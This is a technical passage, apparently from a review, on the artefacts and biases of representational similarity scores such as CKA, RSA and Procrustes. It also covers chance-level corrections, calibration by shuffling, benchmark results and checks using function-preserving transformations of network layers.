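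Part of the gap comes from the order of learning. The networks normally learn the easy feature first, and when Lampinen and colleagues trained the hard feature first, the gap narrowed but didn't close. Another part comes from the number of ways to compute a hard feature. For example, a network can test whether exactly one of two inputs is on by checking "at least one, but not both", or by checking "the first without the second, or the second without the first". The two methods produce different intermediate results in the layer. When the researchers trained the hard feature first and counted all the variance due to its four inputs, the gap disappeared. Some of the original gap therefore reflects a real difference in how networks compute the answer, not an arbitrary stretch.

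Features that were true in only 10 percent of the training examples also took up less variance than those that were true in half. Some of this difference follows from arithmetic, since a yes-or-no feature has variance 0.09 in the first case and 0.25 in the second.

The training method and architecture also affect how much variance each feature gets. Without dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, the easy feature got more variance with every optimiser. With moderate dropout, it still got more with SGD, but the hard feature ended up with slightly more with Adam. In one set of image experiments, colour got the most variance in ordinary convolutional networks and shape got the most in residual networks, even though both learned colour first.

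These biases can have a large effect on CKA. Suppose a layer contains only the two features, which are uncorrelated, and the easy feature has 10 times the variance of the hard one. The layer's CKA is 0.995 with a layer that contains only the easy feature and 0.10 with one that contains only the hard feature. Now suppose another network learned the hard feature first, and its layer gives both features equal variance. Both features can be decoded from this layer just as well, but its CKA with the first layer is only 0.77.

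Lampinen and colleagues found similar problems with RSA. In some cases, two networks trained on the same hard features had a lower RSA score with each other than either had with a network trained only on easy features.

The variance of a feature can still affect robustness and later learning, even when the network doesn't need it for its current answers. A smaller change to the activations was enough to flip the network's answer to the hard question than its answer to the easy one. When Lampinen and colleagues trained a new classifier on the same layer, with a label that both features predicted well, the classifier relied mostly on the easy feature.

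### Optimisers that favour particular axes

The argument about rotations assumes plain gradient descent, but most language models are trained with Adam or a variant of it. Adam divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradient, so the first step depends almost only on the gradient's sign. A gradient of (1, 0) gives a step proportional to (1, 0). If we rotate the gradient by 45 degrees to (0.71, 0.71), the step becomes proportional to (1, 1), which is 1.41 times as long. Adam therefore treats the original axes differently from rotated ones.

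Singh tested the effect on a transformer by training two copies that initially computed the same function and differed only by a rotation of the queries and keys in each attention head. Under gradient descent, the copies remained indistinguishable. Under Adam, they separated at the first step. By the end of training, their query–key products, which determine where each head attends, differed by 56 percent, so the arbitrary choice of starting coordinates had changed what the heads computed.

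Different optimisers can also favour different functions, even when those functions fit the data equally well. Singh used nine optimisers to recover a 40 × 40 matrix of rank 3 from too few measurements to determine it. All nine fitted the measurements almost perfectly. In every run, the four that respect rotations, including gradient descent and a newer method called Muon, came closer to the true matrix than the other five, including Adam. The pattern was less consistent for larger matrices, where Shampoo, which respects rotations, often did worse than Adam.

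Two other papers found that Adam depends on the axes. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) reports that Adam trains less well after certain random rotations of a network's parameters. According to *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?* (2025), rotating the data can change how well a model trained with Adam generalises. So if the neurons of two networks match one to one, the optimiser may be part of the reason.

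### When a task forces neurons to match

The task can also force neurons to match across networks. Yamins and Nayebi prove this for networks that solve a hard enough task with few neurons to spare.

They call a ReLU neuron *used* if its pre-activation is positive for some inputs and negative for others, its outgoing weights aren't all zero, and no other neuron switches on at the same boundary. They measure the difficulty of a task at a given layer by m, the smallest number of used neurons the architecture needs to reach a given loss.

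The **weak–strong theorem** compares the values just before the ReLU in networks A and B. Suppose that at two successive layers, an affine map (a linear map plus a shift) turns A's values into B's without losing information, and that the neurons being compared are used. Then each used neuron in the first of A's two layers is a constant multiple of a different neuron in B. If A reaches the given loss and that layer has d neurons, at least m/d of them have a match.

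The proof relies on the bend in the ReLU:

1. As a function of the values z before A's ReLU, the next layer's values are affine except where a used neuron crosses zero. There the slope changes abruptly.
2. An affine map that loses no information links A's next layer to B's. It can neither remove a change of slope nor create one, so both networks must bend at the same points.
3. A bends where zⱼ = 0 for some neuron j. B bends where one of its own neurons is zero, and that neuron's value is also an affine function of z.
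4. Two non-constant affine functions that are zero at the same points are multiples of each other. B's neuron is therefore a multiple of zⱼ.

For example, if A has a neuron that switches on at z₁ = 0 and the nearest candidate in B switches on at z₁ + z₂ = 0, the two networks bend along different lines, and no affine map can make their next layers agree. The earlier change from (a, b) to (a + b, b) doesn't contradict the theorem, because the values reaching that second ReLU are never negative, so its neurons aren't used.

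A second theorem assumes only that two networks' final layers agree up to an affine map. If each layer is minimal (roughly, has no redundant neurons), the agreement spreads backwards one layer at a time, except for special weights that a random draw would almost never produce. This extends the linear identifiability theorem to earlier layers, but under much stronger conditions. In transformers, the matching of individual axes applies inside the attention and feed-forward parts but not to the residual stream, where representations can still differ by a rotation.

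### The choice of score still matters

Yamins and Nayebi conclude that on hard tasks the choice of similarity measure matters little, and they suggest that researchers stop searching for the right one. But their own appendix proves that CKA can approach zero between networks whose neurons all match. Take two networks that compute the same function from the same two uncorrelated features of equal variance. The first has M copies of the neuron for feature 1 and one for feature 2, and the second has the reverse. Since M copies of a neuron affect CKA in the same way as stretching it by √M, the earlier formula for two stretched copies of a layer gives

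CKA = 2M / (M² + 1).

This is 1 for M = 1, 0.60 for M = 3 and 0.20 for M = 10, and it tends to zero as M grows. Yet every neuron has an exact copy in the other network, and linear regression predicts either layer perfectly from the other.

The theorem still holds because it counts copies of the same neuron only once. Yamins and Nayebi acknowledge the problem. Their conditions give a CKA of 1 after the correction described earlier, which merges duplicates and standardises each neuron's scale. Their claim about metrics is therefore reasonable for linear prediction and corrected scores, but not for CKA as researchers usually compute it.

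### Are real networks close to minimal?

Nobody has measured m for a large network. Yamins and Nayebi argue that m/d may often be moderate or high, because a network can have many redundant weights and still use most of the neurons in a layer. They point out that scaling up language models, data and compute together keeps lowering the loss, which suggests that the models use the extra capacity. This evidence is indirect, because a wider layer can lower the loss and still contain many near-duplicate neurons. Pruning neurons or retraining with narrower layers would test the assumption better.

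*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* questions the broader idea that harder tasks leave fewer solutions. Researchers usually use larger networks for harder tasks, so the number of spare neurons need not fall. The paper also shows that having few neurons doesn't guarantee similar solutions on an easy task. Two-neuron ReLU networks, trained from different random starts to detect whether exactly one of two inputs was on, reached six distinct solutions in two families. The similarity tables of networks from different families were almost uncorrelated. This isn't just an artefact of coordinates, because the two families solved the task with different functions.

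Real networks also match only approximately. Yamins and Nayebi have a version of their theorem for approximate agreement, but they haven't calculated its constants, so it doesn't yet give a usable bound for a particular pair of networks. In an experiment they describe on image classifiers trained from different seeds, a linear map predicted one network from another well just before each ReLU, much less well just after it, and well again before the next. If every neuron in one network were a positive multiple of a neuron in the other, prediction would be just as good after the ReLU. Yamins and Nayebi think the next layer's weights suppress much of the variation that differs between seeds. If so, a low score just after a ReLU may partly reflect activity that has little effect on the rest of the network.

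## How can a researcher tell an artefact from a real difference?

A researcher can test a similarity score by changing things that shouldn't matter and measuring how much the score changes. Shuffling the inputs of one network gives the score expected by chance. The researcher can also use different inputs, another random seed or different coordinates for the activations. Benchmarks on networks with known differences show whether the score tracks behaviour. A gap between two models can pass one of these checks and fail another.

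### Is the score above chance?

Two unrelated layers still get a CKA score above zero. The diagonal of each layer's table holds the dot product of every input's activation vector with itself, which is never negative. If both layers have far more neurons than there are inputs, random activation vectors are almost perpendicular, so the diagonal dominates. Both tables are then close to multiples of the identity matrix, and they match almost perfectly even if the layers have nothing in common.

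Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, quote an approximation for this chance level. For n inputs and random layers of d₁ and d₂ neurons, it simplifies to

CKA ≈ √( d₁/(d₁ + n + 1) × d₂/(d₂ + n + 1) ).

Two layers of 768 neurons therefore have a chance level of 0.61 on 500 sentences and 0.07 on 10,000. The formula assumes uncorrelated neurons with equal variance, but trained layers usually have most of their variance in a few directions, which lowers the chance level.

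A later version of the paper by Kornblith and colleagues gives a correction. The numerator of CKA is, up to a constant, an estimate of how strongly the two tables vary together. The unbiased version of this estimate starts from the tables K and L before centering and sets their diagonals to zero. With ΣM for the sum of all entries of a matrix M, it is

H(K, L) = [ tr(KL) + ΣK ΣL / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2 Σ(KL) / (n − 2) ] / (n(n − 3)).

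The second and third terms center K and L without restoring their diagonals. Debiased CKA is H(K, L) divided by the square root of H(K, K) H(L, L). Its average for unrelated layers is close to zero, so individual scores are sometimes negative.

Murphy and colleagues compared a random 1,024 × 1,024 matrix with other random matrices that had between 10 and 250,000 columns. By the formula above, ordinary CKA should rise from about 0.07 to 0.71 over this range. Debiased CKA stayed at zero. They then compared two image classifiers with the brain activity of people looking at the same photographs. For magnetic recordings (MEG), ordinary CKA was just as high after they shuffled the brain responses so that none was paired with the right photograph, while debiased CKA was zero with or without shuffling. For brain scans (fMRI), debiased CKA showed a small positive match that disappeared with shuffling.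 Without the shuffled control, a researcher could have mistaken the high ordinary CKA for a real match with the MEG data.

Debiasing works only for CKA, and it doesn't correct for choosing the best of many comparisons. Gröger and colleagues propose a calibration that works for any score:

1. Calculate the score s in the usual way.
2. Shuffle the rows of one representation matrix, so that its inputs no longer correspond to those of the other, and recalculate the score. They did this 200 times.
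3. Find the threshold τ that only 5 percent of all these scores exceed.
4. Report (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ.

For example, a raw score of 0.65 becomes 0.13 if the threshold is 0.60, and 0.61 if the threshold is 0.10.

Many studies compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the highest score. Two models with 32 layers each have 1,024 pairs of layers, so the best pair can score well by chance. Gröger and colleagues therefore apply the same shuffle to all the layers of a model and record the highest score each time. Calibrating each pair separately and then taking the maximum still leaves the highest score inflated.

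They used this method to re-examine the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. The hypothesis holds that different models' representations converge as the models become more capable, even when one model processes images and the other text. They tested 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model on 1,024 images with accompanying text. Before calibration, linear CKA correlated at 0.86 with the language model's capability, and Procrustes at 0.89. After calibration, the correlations were 0.45 and 0.39. Much of the apparent convergence had come from comparing wider and deeper models.

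Nearest-neighbour agreement is the share of each input's ten nearest neighbours that both models have in common. Its chance level is 10/1,023, about 1 percent, however wide the models are, and its correlation with capability stayed near 0.85 after calibration. As models become more capable, their representations seem to become more similar in which inputs are close together, but not in the distances between them. Calibration doesn't remove the effect of arbitrary coordinates, however. The digit-network experiment showed that a function-preserving change can replace some of an input's nearest neighbours.

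Passing a shuffling test shows only that two layers are not unrelated. Even an untrained network passes if its activations preserve some of the similarities between the inputs. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, trained one image classifier on correct labels and another on random labels, and left a third untrained. The early layers of the first network had fairly high CKA with those of the other two, although the three networks' filters looked very different and were not equally useful for classification. An untrained copy of the network is therefore a good second baseline.

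### Would other inputs give the same answer?

Drawing new inputs from the same dataset is the easiest test. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) reports that linear CKA barely changed across 500 random subsets of 10,000 images. A version of CKA that depends mostly on nearby inputs varied slightly more, even with 30,000 images. This test can't show whether the scores would change with a different kind of image.

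In a 2026 contest run by Re-Align, a workshop on representational alignment, entrants in one track chose the 20 vision models with the most similar representations, and entrants in the other chose the 1,000 images on which models differed most. Both tracks measured similarity with CKA. *Dogs aren’t Cars* describes winning entries to both tracks. The most similar models had the lowest capacity, which the paper attributes to small models having little room for anything beyond the categories that every competent classifier has to separate. To make models differ, the entry used only pictures of dogs of various breeds.

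*Maximizing Representational Divergence via Semantic Restriction*, which describes an entry to the image track, explains why varied images work badly for this purpose. If the images show dogs, cars and furniture, most of the variance in each table lies between these categories. The roughly 141 models in the contest all classify such images well, so they agree on this part of the variance.

The choice of images can change the score greatly, as in the earlier example of two layers with 10 strong shared directions and 90 weak unrelated ones. If the shared directions only separate eleven categories, CKA is 0.999 on images from all the categories. On images from a single category, the shared directions don't vary, so CKA depends only on the unrelated ones and falls to chance. Both scores are correct, because the networks represent the categories similarly but the images within each category differently.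 A researcher has to decide which of these comparisons the study is about.

A researcher needs to know the right answer in advance to tell whether a choice of inputs makes a conclusion wrong, and not just different. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026) used vowels for this reason in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*. Two resonances of the vocal tract largely determine how a vowel sounds, and ordinary signal processing can measure them from a recording. These measurements give distances between vowels that don't depend on any of the models under comparison. Khaous and Wisniewski used RSA to measure how well 27 representations reproduced these distances in 15 languages. The median score was 0.90 for pre-trained speech and audio models, 0.85 for simple spectral features that involve no learning, and 0.50 for untrained networks.

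In English, the pre-trained models led the spectral features by 0.0545. Two random choices of five English vowels gave leads that differed by 0.146 on average. Increasing the number of vowels from 5 to 28 changed the average lead by only 0.005. Even among sets about as spread out as those of real languages, the choice of vowels had an effect twice as large as the 0.0545 lead.

Five vowels give only ten distances, so large swings are unsurprising. With fourteen vowels, two random choices ranked the 27 representations in nearly the same order (a correlation of 0.93), but with five the correlation was only 0.54. This affects real comparisons because Spanish, Mandarin and Polish have about five vowels each.

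Some analysis choices favoured particular models. Merging the 28 English categories into 12 raised the scores of the six weakest representations by 0.12 on average, but those of the six strongest by only 0.03. Polish was the only language in which the spectral features were ahead, and discarding very short vowels cut their lead from 0.047 to 0.002. Reporting each deep model at its best layer, when a spectral baseline has only one layer, accounted for 46 percent of the reported margin. To rule out such effects, a researcher has to repeat the comparison with other reasonable categories and filters, because Khaous and Wisniewski found no simple statistic that predicted which choices would distort the results.

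### Can the score move while behaviour stays the same?

Two experiments mentioned earlier come from Davari and colleagues, who moved a single input far away and also gave several layers CKA values chosen in advance. They explain the first with a theorem about moving part of the data. Take a centered layer X with n inputs. Leave a share ρ of the inputs where they are, and move all the others by a distance c in the same direction. As c grows, CKA between the original and the changed layer tends to

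ρ/(1 − ρ) × ‖m‖²/v × √D.

Here m is the average activation of the inputs that stayed, v is the average squared length of all the activations, and D = (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ² is the effective number of dimensions, where the λᵢ are the variances along the main directions. The formula follows from the definition of CKA:

1. For large c, the changed table depends almost entirely on which inputs moved. It is close to a multiple of zzᵀ, where z has the entry ρ for each moved input and ρ − 1 for each of the others.
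2. CKA therefore tends to ‖Xᵀz‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖z‖²).
3. Because X is centered, Xᵀz = −nρm. The other two terms are ‖z‖² = nρ(1 − ρ) and ‖XᵀX‖ = nv/√D. Substituting them gives the limit.

Davari and colleagues tested this on 20,000 random points, half in each of two 1,000-dimensional cubes that lay 1.1 units apart. Moving one cube did not change the distances within either cube, but CKA quickly fell below 0.2. The formula gives a limit of 0.11.

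Such a shift leaves the network's function exactly unchanged if its direction is perpendicular to all of the next layer's weights. The last hidden layer of an image classifier often has many such directions, but a hidden layer followed by an equally wide layer may have none. The earlier layers must also be able to produce the shift, so they must distinguish the inputs that move from those that don't. Removing the directions that don't affect the next layer, and then calculating CKA, would undo this version of the manipulation.

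In the other experiment, they trained a small classifier further with a two-term loss. One term kept the outputs close to those of the original network, and the other pulled the CKA values between layers towards a chosen pattern. The procedure reduced the weight on the second term whenever accuracy fell too far. The original network had an accuracy of 85.9 percent, compared with 85.5 percent for a version with high CKA between all layers and 85.4 percent for a version with low CKA between all layers. Other versions had CKA values that formed a picture of a carrot or a Christmas tree when drawn as a grid, and their accuracies were at least 85.3 percent.

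These changes do not strictly preserve the network's function. Networks with accuracies of 85.9 and 85.4 percent could disagree on as many as 28.7 percent of the images if they had no mistakes in common. The training goal makes so much disagreement unlikely, but the accuracies alone don't rule it out. The exact rescalings discussed earlier are better evidence that CKA can fall without any change in function. The new finding is that an ordinary training procedure can also raise CKA, even between the first and last layers. In the network with high CKA between all layers, training did this partly by moving a group of images from one class far away from the rest, although this was not an explicit goal of the training.

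Davari and colleagues constructed these cases on purpose, and they say some of the changes may not occur in many applications. They advise the most caution when a researcher doesn't know how a model was trained, as with many downloadable models. Plotting the activations along their two main directions made the displaced images easy to see, so such a plot is a quick way to look for this problem.

### Does the score track differences we already know about?

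Ding and colleagues also tested kinds of behaviour other than probe accuracy. In each test, they measured every representation's distance from the most accurate one. The table gives the rank correlations between these distances and the differences in accuracy for language models.

| What varied | Test of behaviour | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer | Sentiment probe | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
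| Seed and number of deleted directions | Sentiment probe | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Sentences with misleading word overlap | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pre-training and fine-tuning seeds | Sentences with antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Pre-training and fine-tuning seeds | Sentences with numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

No score is best in every row. Procrustes is the best or close to it in each of the first three rows, and no score works well in the last two.

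Some of the variation between seeds is a real difference in behaviour, which complicates using seeds to set a noise level. The 100 models in the row on fine-tuning seeds performed similarly on ordinary sentences, but their accuracy on the misleading ones ranged from 0 to nearly 60 percent. All three scores partly reflected this difference, even though Ding and colleagues computed them only on ordinary sentences.

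*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 similarity measures on 14 architectures for images, language and graphs. Two of its six tests check whether a score tracks differences in accuracy or in individual predictions. Three check whether it can separate groups of networks trained differently, such as those that learned from random labels or relied on a planted shortcut. The last checks whether layers further apart in a network get lower scores. CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. The best measure for images was a little-used one that compares nearest neighbours.

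The results also varied between tasks. CKA separated the shortcut groups perfectly for one image classifier, scoring 1.00, but scored only 0.38 for BERT, where the best of the 24 measures scored 0.64.

The benchmark includes two versions of Procrustes, only one of which first rescales both representations to the same overall size. In a test with BERT, the version without rescaling was much better at separating networks by how random their training labels had been (0.86 against 0.49). Later weights can undo a change in overall size, so this test may favour measures that are sensitive to arbitrary coordinates, as Wu and colleagues' comparison of model families may have done.

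Comparing predictions avoids part of this problem. Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, trained linear classifiers on the activations of 19 vision models and compared the classifiers' predictions on 20 datasets. They then correlated the similarity of the predictions with the similarity of the models' representations.

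| Score | Average correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|
| Procrustes | 0.70 |
| Linear CKA | 0.66 |
| RSA | 0.53 |
| Linear predictivity | 0.30 |
| CCA | 0.22 |

Some of the 19 models were untrained, and Procrustes separated these from the trained models much better than CCA or linear predictivity did. Since the predictions of trained and untrained models also differ greatly, this one contrast could account for much of the ranking. Procrustes may therefore not be the best measure for comparing two well-trained models. The study also measured behaviour using linear classifiers that the researchers added, so the measured behaviour depends on what a linear classifier can extract.

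Two networks can also get a high similarity score when their individual neurons work differently. In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues used an extra training term to change how a digit classifier's neurons were organised. RSA, CKA and Procrustes scores stayed statistically the same, although the two groups of networks differed in how their neurons were connected and in which parts of the input influenced them.

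### Would an equivalent solution give the same score?

The last check applies random function-preserving changes to each model and recalculates the score. A researcher can do this in four steps:

1. Find out which changes the layer allows.
2. Draw a random change for each model separately, apply it, and confirm that the outputs stay the same.
3. Recalculate the score between the two models, and also between each model and its own changed copy.
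4. Repeat this many times, and compare the results with the original gap and with the scores between training runs that differ only in their seed.

Two hypothetical image classifiers, A and B, each have a ReLU layer with two uncorrelated neurons, one for shape and one for colour. In A, the shape neuron has variance 4 and the colour neuron has variance 1. In B, the variances are swapped. CKA between A and B is 8/17, or 0.47. If copies of the same model trained from different seeds always have a CKA above 0.99, the difference between A and B looks large and reproducible.

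We can multiply each of A's neurons by ½, 1 or 2 at random and compensate in the next layer. The nine combinations of the two factors are equally likely, and CKA depends only on their ratio.

| Shape factor divided by colour factor | Probability | CKA with the original A | CKA with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¼ | 1/9 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| ½ | 2/9 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 3/9 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 2/9 | 0.98 | 0.30 |
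| 4 | 1/9 | 0.97 | 0.26 |

A's outputs are the same in every row, but its CKA with B ranges from 0.26 to 1. One changed copy of A is as dissimilar to the original as B is. The score of 0.47 is therefore no evidence that A and B compute different features. Comparing seeds could not have revealed this, because in this example training sets the scales the same way on every run.

Dividing each neuron's activations by their standard deviation removes the problem, and CKA between A and B becomes 1. The correction can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a third invented model, C, has a shape neuron with variance 4 and a texture neuron with variance 1, where texture is unrelated to shape and colour. Before the correction, C's CKA with A is 0.94, so C looks much more similar to A than B does. After the correction, C's score falls to 0.50, below B's score of 1. Experiments by Lampinen and colleagues suggest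 that the different scales in A and B may still matter for robustness or later training, but it would be wrong to claim that the two layers contain different features.

In wide layers, the variation between random draws can be misleading. In the earlier example of many uncorrelated neurons with random factors between 0 and 2, CKA with the original layer was about 0.75. With 1,000 neurons, the random factors average out, so nearly every draw gives a score close to 0.75, with a standard deviation of less than 0.01. A researcher who looked only at this variation would conclude that the score was stable, so they also have to measure how far it is from the original score.

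The result also depends on the distribution from which we draw the random transformations. Davari and colleagues multiplied simulated activations by random invertible matrices and found that CKA fell to zero. For a wide layer of uncorrelated neurons with equal variance, a matrix of independent random entries with mean zero should give a CKA of about 0.71. If the mean of the entries equals their standard deviation, the score for 1,000 neurons is only about 0.06, because the sum of all the neurons then dominates every column of the transformed activations.

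If the random changes are large enough, almost any gap fails the check, because CKA between functionally identical layers can get close to zero. The changes should therefore be about as large as the differences expected between real networks. For ReLU neurons, one reasonable guide is the ratio of the length of a neuron's outgoing weight vector to the length of its incoming one. Multiplying the incoming weights by the square root of this ratio and dividing the outgoing weights by it makes the two lengths equal, so the variation in this factor across neurons shows how unevenly training has scaled them.

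Armenta's experiment, described earlier, is an example of this check. Random rescaling could explain small differences in CKA but not the gap between architectures.

The scores between training runs also need care, because they depend on the training data. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, studied linear networks with one hidden layer that learn the same task from separate noisy datasets. With α training examples per input dimension, and S for the variance of the true weights divided by that of the noise, the correlation between what two networks learn is

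S / (S + 1/(α − 1)) when α is above 1.

For S = 1, this is 0.09 at α = 1.1, 0.50 at α = 2 and 0.91 at α = 11. Similarity was lowest when the number of examples was close to the number of input dimensions, and more similar networks did not always generalise better. Nonlinear networks followed the same broad pattern. The networks differed in their training data as well as their starting weights, so the numbers don't apply directly to networks that differ only in their seed. The results do show that a baseline from one experiment may be wrong for another with more data or cleaner labels.

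### Which layers need the check

Whether the check is necessary depends on the layer and the score together.

| Layer | Random change to apply | Scores that need the check |
|---|---|---|
| After ReLU | A positive factor for each neuron | CKA, RSA, Procrustes, probes with a weight penalty |
| After GELU, with spare neurons | Duplicated neurons with divided outgoing weights | The same |
| Values in an attention head | An invertible linear map | The same |
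| Last hidden layer of a classifier with few labels | Random activity in directions that the output weights ignore | All of these, and CCA |
| Residual stream with RMSNorm | A rotation of the whole stream | Comparisons of single neurons, probes on standardised activations |

The check is unnecessary for CKA in a residual stream if the researcher makes the LayerNorm correction described earlier. Where the check fails, the researcher can switch to a score with the right invariances or fix the coordinates first, for example by whitening or by constraining the fit.

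### The same mismatch in tests of identifiability

Researchers who study identifiability have a similar problem. They generate data from known factors, train an encoder on it, and score how well the encoder recovered the factors. One common score, the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), pairs each learned coordinate with one factor and averages the correlations. Another, R², measures how well a regression predicts the factors from the learned coordinates.

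*Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) shows that each such score relies on hidden assumptions about the encoder and how the data were generated. When these assumptions fail, the score can indicate recovery where there was none or fail to detect real recovery.

Two cases illustrate both errors. In the first, a theorem guarantees recovery only up to an invertible linear map, and an encoder returns two independent factors of equal variance rotated by 45 degrees. The encoder meets this guarantee and R² is 1, but MCC is only 0.71. In the second, the two factors have a correlation of 0.9, and the encoder returns the first factor twice. MCC is 0.95, although the encoder has lost everything that distinguishes the second factor from the first.
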